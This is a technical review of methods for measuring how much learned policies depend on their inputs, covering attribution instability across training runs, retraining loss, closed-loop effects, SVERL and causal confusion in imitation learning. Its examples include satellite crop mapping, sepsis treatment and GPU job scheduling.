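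The main experiments used seven crops that the network could already classify well, including wheat, corn and grapevine. The researchers trained the full network twice, as Run A and Run B, with the same code, settings and random seed. The two runs ended with different weights because some operations on graphics processors are not exactly repeatable. They were about equally accurate, with mIoU scores of 0.9131 and 0.9137. For each crop, mIoU divides the area where both the prediction and the truth show that crop by the area where either does. It then averages the results over all crops, and a perfect score is 1.

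The researchers ranked the bands with Shapley scores and with occlusion, which sets one band to zero throughout the season. On Run B, they also used GradientSHAP, a gradient-based approximation of Shapley scores. All three methods gave higher scores to bands in the red, near-infrared and shortwave infrared regions, as vegetation experts would expect.

The researchers next ran deletion and insertion tests on the frozen networks. Deletion removes the bands one at a time, most important first, and tracks the probability that the network gives to the right crop. Insertion starts with no bands and adds them in the same order. With Run A's Shapley ranking, the average probability was 0.076 during deletion and 0.635 during insertion, against 0.259 for a random order in both tests. Run B's results were nearly the same. Setting bands to zero favours rankings that were computed the same way, so the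 researchers also replaced each band with the same band from another patch. This narrowed Run A's deletion gap to 0.253 against 0.326 for a random order, but the ranking still passed. Occlusion passed too. GradientSHAP failed the zero-filling test, with a deletion score of 0.260 against 0.245 for a random order.

Finally, they trained new networks from scratch on five bands at a time, with five seeds for each set. With ten bands in all, keeping one half of a ranking removes the other half, so each result is also the retraining loss of a group of five:

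| Bands kept | Bands removed | mIoU (mean ± SD) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | none | 0.9106 ± 0.0024 | – |
| Run A's top five | Run A's bottom five | 0.8893 ± 0.0044 | 0.0213 |
| Run A's bottom five | Run A's top five | 0.9047 ± 0.0027 | 0.0059 |
| Run B's top five | Run B's bottom five | 0.9053 ± 0.0036 | 0.0053 |
| Run B's bottom five | Run B's top five | 0.8982 ± 0.0030 | 0.0124 |

Removing the five bands that Run A ranked least important lowered the score more than removing the five it ranked most important. With Run B's ranking, removing the top five lowered the score more, as expected. Yet the two top fives share four bands. The fifth is a shortwave infrared band (B12) in Run A and a red-edge band (B05) in Run B. Replacing B12 with B05 raised the score by 0.016 with one set of other bands and by 0.007 with another. Across 20 further random sets of five, including B12 changed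 the score by less than 0.001 on average, and including B05 changed it by 0.003. A band's value depends heavily on which other bands the network has.

These gaps are small compared with the network's overall accuracy. Most sets of five did about equally well, and the spread between sets (a standard deviation of 0.0058) was not much larger than the spread between seeds (0.0040). Run A's top five was still the worst of the 23 sets compared at one seed. Other choices also affected the result. When the researchers ranked Run A's bands by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, one band changed places and the top five did better by 0.006, though with only three seeds. When they tested on other parts of the data, Run A's bottom five did better four times out of five and tied once.

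The researchers measured redundancy among the chosen bands with the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the bands' correlation matrix. For five bands, the ratio is 5 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. It ranged from 1.35 to 2.62 across all 252 possible sets of five. Three mixtures of the ten bands capture 98.4% of their variance. This redundancy helps explain why so many sets of five are nearly interchangeable.

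Redundancy doesn't explain why Run A's top five bands did worst. That set was less redundant than the bottom five (2.39 against 1.81) and captured more of the variance in the full ten bands (99% against 93%). It also ranked above 92% of all sets when tested with a simpler classifier that treats each pixel separately. None of the redundancy measures predicted how well the 23 sets would retrain. Tahiliani and colleagues therefore call redundancy a plausible explanation and a warning sign, and they recommend retraining on a few sets before choosing bands.

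The reversal also did not appear with the full list of 18 crops. Every set of five bands lost between 0.026 and 0.032, and the top five beat the bottom five by 0.005, which could easily be chance. With one, two or three bands, the top and bottom of Run A's ranking did equally well.

The study covers one type of network and one dataset, with at most five seeds per set. It tests attribution rankings, none of which came from correlating a band with the network's output, so it is indirect evidence on deployment correlation. It shows that a ranking can describe a frozen network well, by the usual tests, and still poorly predict what a retrained network needs.

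### One ranking for many models

Runs A and B are an example of training-run variation, in which equally accurate models from nominally the same training have different importance scores. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this variation forces a choice. They define three properties that a ranking of inputs might have:

- It is faithful to a model if it places input j above input k whenever the model's score for j is higher.
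- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair, without ties.

The theorem is that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if, for some pair of inputs j and k, j scores higher in one possible model and k scores higher in another. This is because a complete ranking must put one of the two first, say j. If the ranking is also stable, it must put j first for every model, including the one in which k scores higher, so it is not faithful to that model.

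The authors checked the proof, which they admit is simple, in the proof assistant Lean. Collinearity makes the condition likely to hold, because when two inputs carry nearly the same information, a trained network can rely on either one without losing accuracy. The proof doesn't use collinearity.

Deployment correlation ranks the inputs of one policy, so another training run may give a different ranking. Retraining loss, averaged over many seeds, gives one ranking for the learner, but that ranking need not match the deployed policy. The instability of deployment correlation may be mild in practice. If two inputs correlate at 0.98, and one policy uses only the first while another uses only the second, the deployment correlations are 1 and 0.98 for the first policy and 0.98 and 1 for the second. The ranking reverses, but each value changes by only 0.02. A frozen-policy score such as permutation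 importance would instead give each input its full value under one policy and zero under the other.

How often rankings reverse depends both on correlation and on how large the average difference between two inputs' scores is relative to its variation across runs. If that difference is roughly Gaussian across runs, with mean Δ and standard deviation σ, a single run gives the wrong order with probability Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. This probability is 50% when the inputs are equally important (Δ = 0), 16% when Δ = σ and 2% when Δ = 2σ.

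Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 inputs. Two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order of importance in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and changed order in only 2%. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9 inside each group of inputs, pairs from the same group changed order in 48% of comparisons, and pairs from different groups in under 2%.

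Across all 435 pairs in the cancer data, 37% changed order more than a tenth of the time. This figure is too high for variation between training runs alone, because each model had its own split into training and test cases. When every model used the same training and test cases, it fell to 23%. Small neural networks were much less stable, with 87% of pairs changing order that often. The approximate method used to compute their scores added some noise, but repeating the computation on one network made only 11% of pairs unstable.

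### First movers in boosted trees

Boosting can make a model favour one of several similar inputs, because it adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left. If the first tree happens to split on input A rather than its near-duplicate B, it removes part of the signal that both carry. The remaining signal slightly favours A, so later trees tend to choose A again. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) call this first-mover bias in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*.

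Their most direct test used a group of five equally important inputs that correlated at 0.9. As they added trees to a single model, the importance scores became increasingly concentrated on one input. When they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the scores, the concentration stayed flat.

They then repeated the full procedure 50 times and measured how well the rankings agreed. At a correlation of 0.9, the average rank correlation between repetitions was 0.958 for the usual practice of explaining the best of 30 models, 0.938 for one very large model with about 15,000 trees, and 0.977 for scores averaged over independent models. Retraining with new seeds did as well as their more elaborate method of choosing diverse models.

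They attribute the large model's poor result to its long chain of trees. That is probably part of the reason, but the large model was also the least stable when the inputs were uncorrelated (0.955), and its prediction error was about a fifth higher than that of the best of 30. Some of its instability is likely due to ordinary overfitting.

Retraining with new seeds cannot remove all the variation in importance scores. In a separate experiment, Caraker and colleagues combined each of seven random draws of data with each of seven training seeds. For the best single model, the training seed accounted for 41% of the variance in importance scores and the data for 38%. Averaging over models made the total variance much smaller, with the seed accounting for 16% of it and the data for 74%. An analyst who retrains many times on one dataset will therefore get stable scores that still partly reflect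 chance features of that dataset.

### Averaging models or averaging scores

An analyst with several trained models can compute an importance score for each and average the scores, or average the models' predictions and compute one score for the combined model. The results differ because squared error is not linear in the predictions. In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) argue for combining the models when the score is a retraining loss.

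Their reason is that retraining loss is a difference between two errors, and each trained model has some avoidable error of its own. Write E for the avoidable error of the full model and E₋ⱼ for that of the model without input j. Then

estimated loss − true loss ≈ E₋ⱼ − E

plus sampling noise from the test set. If the smaller model happens to train badly, the input looks more important than it is. If the full model trains badly, the input looks less important. Averaging the scores over many runs makes E₋ⱼ − E steadier but does not reduce it. Averaging the predictions makes the models themselves better, so both terms shrink. If avoidable error comes only from variation between runs, B models whose predictions correlate at ρ leave a fraction ρ + (1 − ρ)/B of the original discrepancy. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, that is 55%.

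In simulations with 20 inputs, the combined model gave more accurate retraining losses than averaged scores for both neural networks and tree models, and it separated relevant from irrelevant inputs better. When the researchers predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 people, a combination of ten models explained 62% of the variance, compared with 54% for the average single model. The combined model also gave clearer scores to two proteins with known links to insulin and body fat, whose averaged scores were barely distinguishable from zero. Combining models rather than averaging their scores made much less difference for permutation and conditional permutation, because these methods use the same model on both sides of the subtraction and most of its avoidable error cancels.

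This finding is compatible with the boosted-tree paper's report that explaining a single ensemble does not cure instability. That paper tested one boosted model of 2,000 trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before, whereas Paillard and colleagues combine models trained separately. Combining models has a drawback for auditors if the deployed policy is a single network, because a retraining loss from ten combined networks shows which inputs a better learner would need, and the deployed network may have needed different ones.

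### Seeds, intervals and groups

The satellite study shows how many seeds it can take to establish a retraining loss. With five seeds for each of two sets of bands, the ten results can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest two-sided p-value an exact permutation test can give is 2/252, or 0.008. Run A's comparison reached that minimum because every network trained on the bottom five bands beat every network trained on the top five. After correction for six comparisons, the p-value was 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. With four seeds per set, no result could have been below that limit after the same correction.

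The number of runs needed to rank two inputs depends on how far apart they are. Averaging over M runs divides the standard deviation by √M, so the chance of ranking them wrongly falls to 5% when M = 2.7 × σ²/Δ², where Δ is the true difference and σ is the run-to-run standard deviation. If Δ is half of σ, 11 runs are enough. If it is a tenth, the analyst needs 271. For the two tumour measurements, averages over ten models still disagreed about the order 45% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report that averaging all 50 models reduced this to zero, but they had only 50 models, so they probably had no second average to compare with the first. Reporting the two inputs as tied would be more honest and take fewer runs.

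A confidence interval is more useful than a significance test because it also shows how large the loss could be. Removing Run A's top five bands lowered mIoU by 0.0059. Based on the standard deviations in the table, the 95% interval for that loss is about 0.002 to 0.010, so the loss is probably real and almost certainly small. The interval covers only variation between seeds. The ten-band network's accuracy varied about twice as much when the researchers changed the test patches as it did between seeds, so a planner who cares about other fields should repeat the comparison on several data splits.

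Detecting a redundant pair requires removing both inputs together, because removing them one at a time won't reveal it, even with more seeds or a narrower interval. Suppose the insurer drops both the claim amount and the page count, and the share of wrong answers that reach the reviewer falls from 80% to 68%. This joint loss of 12 points is more than the 10 points lost by removing disagreement. The separate losses were only 1 point and 0, so the insurer can drop either input if it keeps the other.

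Caraker and colleagues suggest grouping inputs that correlate above 0.5, reporting one total for each group, and noting that the order within a group is arbitrary. They propose this for Shapley scores, but it suits retraining loss equally well. Pairwise correlations will miss an input that several others can replace only in combination, so removing further inputs in batches and watching for a sudden fall in performance is also useful, as ROAR does with pixels. Zhao and colleagues also argue for deleting successive batches in forecasting, because a poor ranking leaves substitutes in place. The rankings they compared performed almost equally well on a dataset where one input dominated and substitutes were rare.

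Grouping inputs is less helpful when almost all of them overlap. The ten satellite bands nearly form a single group, and removing them all would leave the network with no input. It makes more sense to ask how many bands the system needs. With only five bands, mIoU in the seven-crop task fell by 0.005 to 0.021, depending on which five the network used. With only the band that Run A ranked last, it fell by 0.107 to 0.803.

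## Policies that act on their surroundings

Unlike the insurer's policy, some learned policies work in a closed loop, meaning that their decisions affect the inputs they receive next. A driving policy's steering changes the next camera image, and a treatment policy's doses affect the patient's next blood test. Removing an input changes such a policy's decisions, which in turn changes the cases it meets later. The formulas in the earlier sections assume that the mix of cases stays the same, so they can be badly wrong for these policies.

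### An input held steady

In an invented example, a policy heats or cools a room once a minute. One input is the error e, the difference between the room's temperature and the target. The other is a forecast d of how much the weather will warm or cool the room in the next minute. The policy's score is its command u, the number of degrees by which it changes the temperature. Opening doors and other surprises add noise w, so

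next e = e + d + u + w

Suppose d has a standard deviation of 1 degree and w has one of 0.1, and both are independent from minute to minute. The best policy is u = −e − d. It cancels the current error e and the coming effect of the weather d, so the only error left a minute later is the new noise w.

The policy keeps the error so small that the error contributes only 0.01 of the command's variance of 1.01, while the forecast contributes 1. At deployment, the command therefore has a correlation of −0.995 with the forecast and −0.10 with the error.

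If the policy has to learn without the thermometer, the best it can do is u = −d, which never corrects the noise. The errors accumulate, and their variance grows by 0.01 every minute. If it has to learn without the forecast, the best policy is u = −e, which corrects each change in the weather a minute late. Its error has a variance of 1.01 however long it runs.

| Test | Error e | Forecast d |
|---|---|---|
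| Correlation with the command | −0.10 | −0.995 |
| Shuffle the input in a log: mean squared change in the command | 0.02 | 2 |
| Retrain a model to predict the logged command: added squared error | 0.01 | 1 |
| Retrain the policy and run it: added squared temperature error at minute 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The same at minute 1,000 | 9.99 | 1.00 |

The first three tests need only a log of the original policy, and they all make the thermometer look nearly worthless. The last two require running the new policy in the room. After about 100 minutes the order reverses, and the loss from removing the thermometer keeps growing.

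Under the earlier formulas, the two measures always rank the inputs in the same order when there are only two. That still holds for predicting the logged command, as the third row shows. It doesn't hold for keeping the room at the right temperature, because a small mistake in each command affects what the policy has to correct in the next minute.

A low correlation in a closed loop can therefore mean that the policy is using an input well. A log that includes start-ups and changes of target would be more informative, because the error is large at those times. If the error's standard deviation were 1 degree, like the forecast's, its correlation with the command would be −0.71.

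### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Many closed-loop policies come from reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers call the policy and the system that carries it out, together, an agent. An agent's return is the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards sometimes counting for less.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, pointed out that an input can affect what an agent does without affecting how well it does. In their example, an agent turns left at a junction if it sees a road sign and right if it doesn't, and both turns lead to a shortest route. The sign decides the turn but contributes nothing to performance. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, extended this into a framework called SVERL,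 which keeps three questions apart:

- Behaviour is how the agent acts, measured by the probability that it chooses an action.
- The outcome is what follows from its actions, measured by its expected return.
- A prediction is an estimate of that return, made by the agent or by an observer.

In the 2025 version of the road-sign example, a vehicle passes two junctions, each with a sign that gives the direction and distance to the vehicle's destination. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. The vehicle follows the arrows. Each turn gives a reward of −1 and arriving gives 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would lead to an equally short route, but turning right at the second would take the vehicle off the map and end the trip with a return of −1.

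To give an input credit, the analyst has to decide how the agent would act without it. SVERL averages the agent's own choices over the states that look the same when the input is missing:

probability of action a = Σ p(s | known inputs) × π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the original policy chooses a in state s, and p(s | known inputs) is the share of time the policy spends in s among the states that match the known inputs. Beechey and colleagues prove that no other policy restricted to the known inputs comes closer to the original in mean squared difference of action probabilities.

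In the example, the vehicle spends half its decisions at each junction. If it can read either the direction or the distance, it knows which junction it has reached and acts as before. If it can read neither, it turns left or right with equal probability. To calculate the outcome, SVERL removes the inputs only at the junction under study and lets the vehicle see normally everywhere else. Shapley values then divide each change between the two inputs:

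| Quantity | Junction | Either or both inputs known | Neither known | Credit to each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the turn it takes | First | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| | Second | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Outcome: expected return | First | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| | Second | 9 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Prediction: estimated return | First | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 |
| | Second | 9 | 8.5 | 0.25 |

The sign at the first junction determines the vehicle's behaviour there but doesn't improve the outcome. It helps an observer predict the return because it shows that the vehicle is still far from its destination. Over this trip, the direction and the distance both correlate perfectly with the turn, but neither correlation shows that the first turn doesn't matter. The retraining loss for each input is zero, because a new policy could identify the junction from the other input.

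The credit each input gets depends on the assumption about missing inputs. Beechey and colleagues also consider a vehicle that reads only the arrow and turns at random when it can't see one. In that case, the distance gets no credit and the direction gets all 5 points at the second junction. The averaging rule gives the distance half the credit whether or not the vehicle's program uses it. Conditional Shapley scores credit any unused proxy in the same way.

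They accept this because trained networks rarely ignore an input entirely, and because filling in values independently would create signs that the vehicle never encounters, such as a right arrow with 2 miles. As with shuffling, though, an auditor concerned about faulty sensors may want to test such combinations.

### Why SVERL does not retrain

Beechey and colleagues decided against training a new policy for each set of available inputs. Learning may fail when the agent can see only part of its situation. Even if it succeeds, the new policy solves a different problem. If the original agent was far from optimal, or didn't learn from rewards at all, an optimised replacement may act quite differently from how the original would have acted without the input. They also rejected giving the agent a special "unknown" value, since an agent that never received this value in training would not have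 learned what it means.

These are good reasons not to use retraining to explain a particular agent. But a failure to learn without a sensor is relevant to deciding whether to keep it.

Retraining would also give misleading results if the analyst removed an input in only one state. If both readings went blank only at the second junction, a new policy could learn that a blank means "turn left" and perform as well as before. The blank would reveal the correct action, as the masks in ROAR can. Averaging the original agent's choices avoids this, because that agent isn't retrained and so can't learn what a blank means.

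The 2023 paper distinguishes between removing an input in one state and removing it in every state. For a driving agent, seeing a pedestrian may matter greatly in a few situations, while road markings may matter a little in nearly all of them. The effect of removing an input everywhere is closer to the loss from retraining without it, but the agent still doesn't adapt to the missing input.

An input can also have a negative contribution. In one of the paper's grid worlds, an agent starts in one of two neighbouring squares. It should go east from the first, and north from the second and every later square. An agent that knows neither coordinate goes east with probability 1/7, the share of correct moves that are eastward. If it knows only the row, which the two starting squares share, the probability rises to 1/3. This makes the wrong move more likely in the second square, so Beechey and colleagues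 find that the row lowers performance there. Across the whole grid, the row contributes 0.64 to the return and the column 1.43. A simulated taxi also does worse if it knows the passenger's destination but not the pickup point, because it is more likely to head for the destination empty.

### Which score to correlate

The distinction between outcomes and predictions matters for deployment correlation because a reinforcement learning agent may both rate actions and estimate the return. Beechey and colleagues criticise earlier studies for treating Shapley values computed on the estimated return as an explanation of performance.

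Noughts and crosses is their clearest example. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the correct estimate of its return is zero in every position. Because the estimate never varies, no square contributes to it, and its correlation with any square is undefined. But when the opponent has two marks in a row, the agent will lose unless it sees them and blocks the third square. The outcome scores correctly give those two marks the most credit.

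The opposite happens in a grid where going north is always right. The agent's choice never varies, so hiding both coordinates from it would not change its behaviour or its return. The estimated return does vary, because it is higher in the row nearer the goal. An analyst who correlated the inputs with this estimate would wrongly conclude that the agent relies on the row.

Averaging SVERL scores across states can also mislead. Beechey and colleagues prove that an input's behaviour scores for a given action average exactly zero over the states the agent visits, as do its prediction scores. Both measure departures from an average, and these cancel, so a zero average is no evidence that the input is unimportant. Outcome scores need not cancel, but Beechey and colleagues leave open whether the average outcome score means anything useful.

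Exact scores take a lot of computation because the calculation covers every set of inputs. The largest case in the 2025 paper is a small Minesweeper board with 16 inputs and about 175,000 states. A policy with 47 inputs would have about 140 trillion sets. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train networks to estimate the scores instead. For outcomes, they train one network to estimate the return for every state and set of inputs, which avoids solving a separate learning problem for each combination. They also address agents that keep learning, whose explanations go out of date, and logs collected by a different policy from the one under study.

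### Causal confusion

In the cases so far, an informative input could at worst add a little noise. In a closed loop, an input can carry information about the right decision and still make the trained policy much worse. The standard account is *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019).

Imitation learning trains a policy on an expert's recorded decisions. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats this as ordinary prediction of what the expert did from what the expert saw. In one example, a network learns to drive from pictures that show both the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network can predict braking very well from the light alone, because a driver who is braking in one frame is usually still braking in the next. On the road, a network that relies on the light doesn't start braking, because the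 light comes on only after it brakes. A second network, trained on the same pictures with the dashboard covered, has to use what is on the road, such as a pedestrian, and drives well.

Suppose a driver brakes half the time and switches between braking and not braking in one frame out of 20. A policy that copies the driver's previous action is then right in 95% of recorded frames. If a network that uses the view of the road is right in only 90%, the copying policy will score higher in a test on recorded driving. In use, however, it repeats its own last action instead of the driver's, so if it starts without braking, it never brakes.

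De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the network's inputs in five standard tasks. Two were simulated control problems: MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, and Hopper, in which a one-legged robot must move forward. The other three were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, where they printed a symbol for the previous action on the screen. For comparison, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations without the previous action. In the two control problems, they replaced it with random noise so that both networks had the same number of inputs.

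All the networks predicted held-out expert decisions almost perfectly. When they acted for themselves, the networks that did not receive the previous action as an input approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that did receive it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network that received the previous action predicted the expert better but played worse.

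The driving result, which de Haan and colleagues took from a 2019 study by Wang and colleagues, shows the same pattern in a realistic video game. Both policies saw the road from above, and one also received the car's recent path.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
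| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The sign of history's retraining loss depends on the measure of performance. Removing history raises prediction error by 0.155, so the loss is positive by that measure. Measured by distance, the loss is −124, because the policy without history drove 86% further. History also about doubles the number of collisions, but an analyst who retrained correctly and then tested on recorded data would recommend keeping it.

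The collision counts in these driving results vary too much to be convincing alone, though De Haan and colleagues call the results strong evidence. The five controlled tasks are better evidence for the cause, because the researchers knew exactly what they had added and knew that the expert's decisions did not depend on it.

The copier's decisions follow the brake light perfectly, so deployment correlation reveals that it depends on the light, but not that the dependence is harmful. Statistics from the demonstrations don't identify the harmful input either. In MountainCar, the two inputs that the expert used carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the previous action carried 0.654. Controlling for the previous state and action reduced all three to less than 0.03 bits, so anyone using a standard test would have concluded that none of them was a cause.

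### Finding the harmful input

Since the log could not settle the question, de Haan and colleagues let the policies act. Their method resembles retraining on every set of inputs, but it trains only one network:

1. During training, hide a random set of inputs from each example, and tell the network which ones are hidden. The network learns to act with any set.
2. Choose a set of inputs, run the network with only those inputs for one episode, and record the return.
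3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the return from which inputs were present.
4. Choose the next set at random, favouring inputs that the regression associates with higher returns. Repeat, and finally keep the most promising set.

Each coefficient in the regression estimates how much an input adds to the return, and it can be negative. The coefficient is therefore similar to retraining loss, but it is measured in closed loop and takes less compute. Because the regression is linear, it can't represent two inputs that help only in combination.

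On MountainCar and Hopper, the method identified the true causes after tens of episodes and recovered most of the lost performance. An alternative version queries the expert for actions in the states where the differently masked policies disagree most. It also worked on those two tasks but was ineffective on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues say it failed there because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

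The method needs inputs that each describe one thing, because hiding a mixed input removes part of a useful signal along with part of the harmful one. Mixing MountainCar's inputs together by a random rotation lowered the return from −137 to −145 with test episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. The games required first training another network to convert each screen into 30 or 50 separate numbers.

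Later work has made it less clear that history should simply go. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, consider two kinds of hidden influence on the recorded actions. One is something the expert knew and the learner doesn't, such as seasonal demand when an airline sets its prices. The other is noise that the expert didn't know about either, such as changes in operating costs that feed into the final price. History helps with the first, since past prices contain clues about the season. It causes trouble with the second:

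E[recorded action | history] = E[intended action | history] + E[noise | history]

Behavioural cloning learns the left side. If the noise persists and has already affected the earlier states and actions, the last term is not zero, and the clone learns to reproduce the noise as if the expert had intended it.

Their solution keeps history as an input and changes the training. They assume that noise at one time is independent of noise k steps earlier, so history from before that point contains no information about the current noise. They then look for a policy whose errors average zero given only this older history, which statisticians call an instrument. In their simulations, including several robot-control tasks, this method imitated the expert better than earlier causal methods. It relies on the noise being added to the action and on a good estimate of k. When the noise lasts longer, the older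 history contains less information about the present, so the policy is harder to estimate.

A negative retraining loss depends on the training method as well as the input. The driving policy did better without history when trained by behavioural cloning, but a different method might have made good use of it.

Testing retrained policies in the environment is practical, at least in simulation. In *Explaining Imitation Learning through Frames*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) retrained policies for two Atari games on randomly masked demonstrations, using 100 masked sets for each combination of seed and masking level. They scored each policy by its return over 20 trials. They removed stretches of the demonstrations rather than inputs, so their results show which moments of play are useful for training. They covered on-screen indicators such as the game score to avoid causal confusion.

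### One treatment policy, two frozen-policy scores

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* compares two ways of disturbing the inputs of one reinforcement learning policy. The policy treats sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, by choosing doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Each dose has five levels, which gives 25 possible actions. A benchmark built from about 17,000 hospital records simulates the patients and groups their conditions into 716 states. The policy receives each state as 47 numbers, such as age, laboratory results and recent doses.

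The benchmark is small enough for a program to calculate the probability of survival exactly instead of estimating it from simulated patients. The best possible policy achieves 0.8751, which the trained policy matches, and the worst achieves 0.633.

The first test, pruning, sets all the network's weights for one input to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. The program then works out which states the altered policy would reach and recalculates survival. The second test, permutation, records how shuffling an input changes the chosen action in each state. In SVERL's terms, pruning measures an input's effect on the outcome, and permutation measures its effect on behaviour.

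Both tests ranked the amount of fluid the patient received in the previous four hours first among the inputs. It was the most important input by permutation in 93.4% of states, and every simulated patient passes through at least one such state. The paper suggests that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, and warns that this may not carry over to patients outside the benchmark.

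The two tests together are good evidence that this policy uses the previous dose, but the reason is less certain. Each state has one fixed set of 47 numbers, so the policy only needs to recognise which state it is in, and it may be using the previous dose to tell similar states apart. A high correlation between the previous dose and the recommended one would fit the idea that the policy continues the last dose, while a low correlation would suggest that it uses the input in some other way.

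The tests also can't show that a policy needs this input. The other 46 numbers probably distinguish most of the states, so a policy trained without the previous dose might achieve the same survival. Another weakness is that pruning has the same effect as setting the input to zero, which may make the policy behave as if every patient had received no fluid, or an average amount, depending on how the inputs are scaled.

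Pruning captures the later effects of a changed dose, because the dose alters the next state and the survival figure includes everything that happens afterwards. Permutation on a list of states would miss these effects, as it did for the thermometer. However, the calculation is exact only for the benchmark, which is based on records from 2001 to 2012. The study also covers a single trained policy, so another training run might rely on different inputs.

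### Inputs needed for learning but not for acting

*Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (Terpin and D'Andrea, 2025) describes a retraining experiment on a physical system. An agent controlled the rotation of a cylinder in a tabletop water channel. One task was to increase the drag on the cylinder, and the other was to reduce it. The agent always received the measured drag, its previous command and the motor's actual speed. In half of the runs it also received a detailed map of the water's flow, computed from images of the channel.

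They trained ten agents for each combination of task and inputs. Each agent had 60 one-minute episodes, with a minute's rest before each to let the water settle. They also recorded commands from agents that had the flow map, then replayed the commands as a fixed sequence with no inputs. The table gives the change in drag as a percentage of its level without control.

| Task | Trained with flow map | Trained without | Retraining loss (points) | Replay of recorded commands |
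|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase drag | 25.5 ± 0.9 | 1.8 ± 4.3 | 23.7 | 23.2 ± 2.2 |
| Reduce drag | 32.4 ± 1.6 | 31.4 ± 2.1 | 1.0 | 32.1 ± 3.0 |

The two tasks used the same equipment, learner and inputs, and their rewards differed only in sign. Yet the flow map was essential for one task and almost unnecessary for the other, so retraining loss depends on the task as well as on the input and the learner.

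The replays show that the flow map mainly helped the agents learn. Agents that learned to increase drag without it lost 23.7 points, but replacing a trained agent with a fixed sequence, which removes every input, lowered performance by only 2.3 points. An even simpler sequence, rotating the cylinder back and forth in a regular rhythm known from older experiments, increases drag by 26.6%. So a good policy without the flow map exists, but the agents didn't find it in an hour of training. This is the sort of learning failure that led Beechey and colleagues to avoid retraining.

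Terpin and D'Andrea trace the difference between the tasks to what happens just after the cylinder starts to move. Drag fell at first in 94.4% of the recorded episodes they analysed, and in 96.1% of the episodes that went on to achieve a lasting increase. An agent trained to reduce drag gets an immediate reward for moving, while one trained to increase it gets a penalty before any benefit. This explanation is plausible, and the failure recurred with other learning algorithms and other restricted sets of inputs. But Terpin and D'Andrea did not change the initial fall in drag to see whether the difference would disappear, and longer training or a different reward might also have helped.

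Deployment correlation would be hard to interpret in this system. The cylinder's rotation shapes the flow behind it, so the flow map would probably correlate with the commands even during a replay, when no policy is using the map. As with the brake light, the action causes the input. An analyst could measure the correlation in replays as a baseline and look for any correlation beyond it.

Replays show that an agent could do without corrections while it acts, but not that the trained network ignores the flow map. They also began from settled water, and Terpin and D'Andrea did not test them after a disturbance, which a fixed sequence can't correct. For someone deciding whether to buy flow cameras, the relevant loss depends on when the cameras would be missing. In the drag-increasing task, the loss is 23.7 points if they are missing from the start, but could be as low as 2.3 if they are available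 in the laboratory and absent only in service, provided that conditions in service match those in the laboratory.

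## Reports on schedulers, recommenders and model selectors

Reports on the five practical decision systems discussed here include Shapley scores, shuffling scores and retraining losses, but no deployment correlations. They show how retraining loss compares with frozen-policy scores and how it changes with the performance measure, but they provide only indirect evidence about deployment correlation.

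### Job profile or duration

After a scheduler places a job on a machine with graphics processors (GPUs), the job must download its software and start up before it can compute. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, studied 40 million job runs in a public Alibaba trace. In 52.7% of them, the job never became ready, even though its machine had enough GPUs. Their policy predicts each job's chance of becoming ready and admits the most promising jobs first.

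The predictor is a set of boosted trees with nine inputs in five groups. On machines it had not seen in training, it ranked jobs with an AUC of 0.819. To score a group, Zhang and Liao calculated Shapley scores φ for 20,000 held-out runs, dropped the signs, added the scores within the group and averaged over the runs:

contribution of group G = average over runs of Σ |φ_k|, for inputs k in G

They also removed each group and recorded the fall in AUC. They say the two sets of results come from independent fits, which implies that they retrained the model for the ablation.

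| Group | Inputs | Shapley contribution | Share | AUC lost without the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job profile | 4 | 0.9874 | 38.3% | 0.0328 |
| Duration | 1 | 0.6606 | 25.6% | 0.0669 |
| GPU model | 1 | 0.4710 | 18.3% | 0.0409 |
| Scheduling and concurrency | 2 | 0.2857 | 11.1% | 0.0133 |
| Request size | 1 | 0.1748 | 6.8% | 0.0098 |

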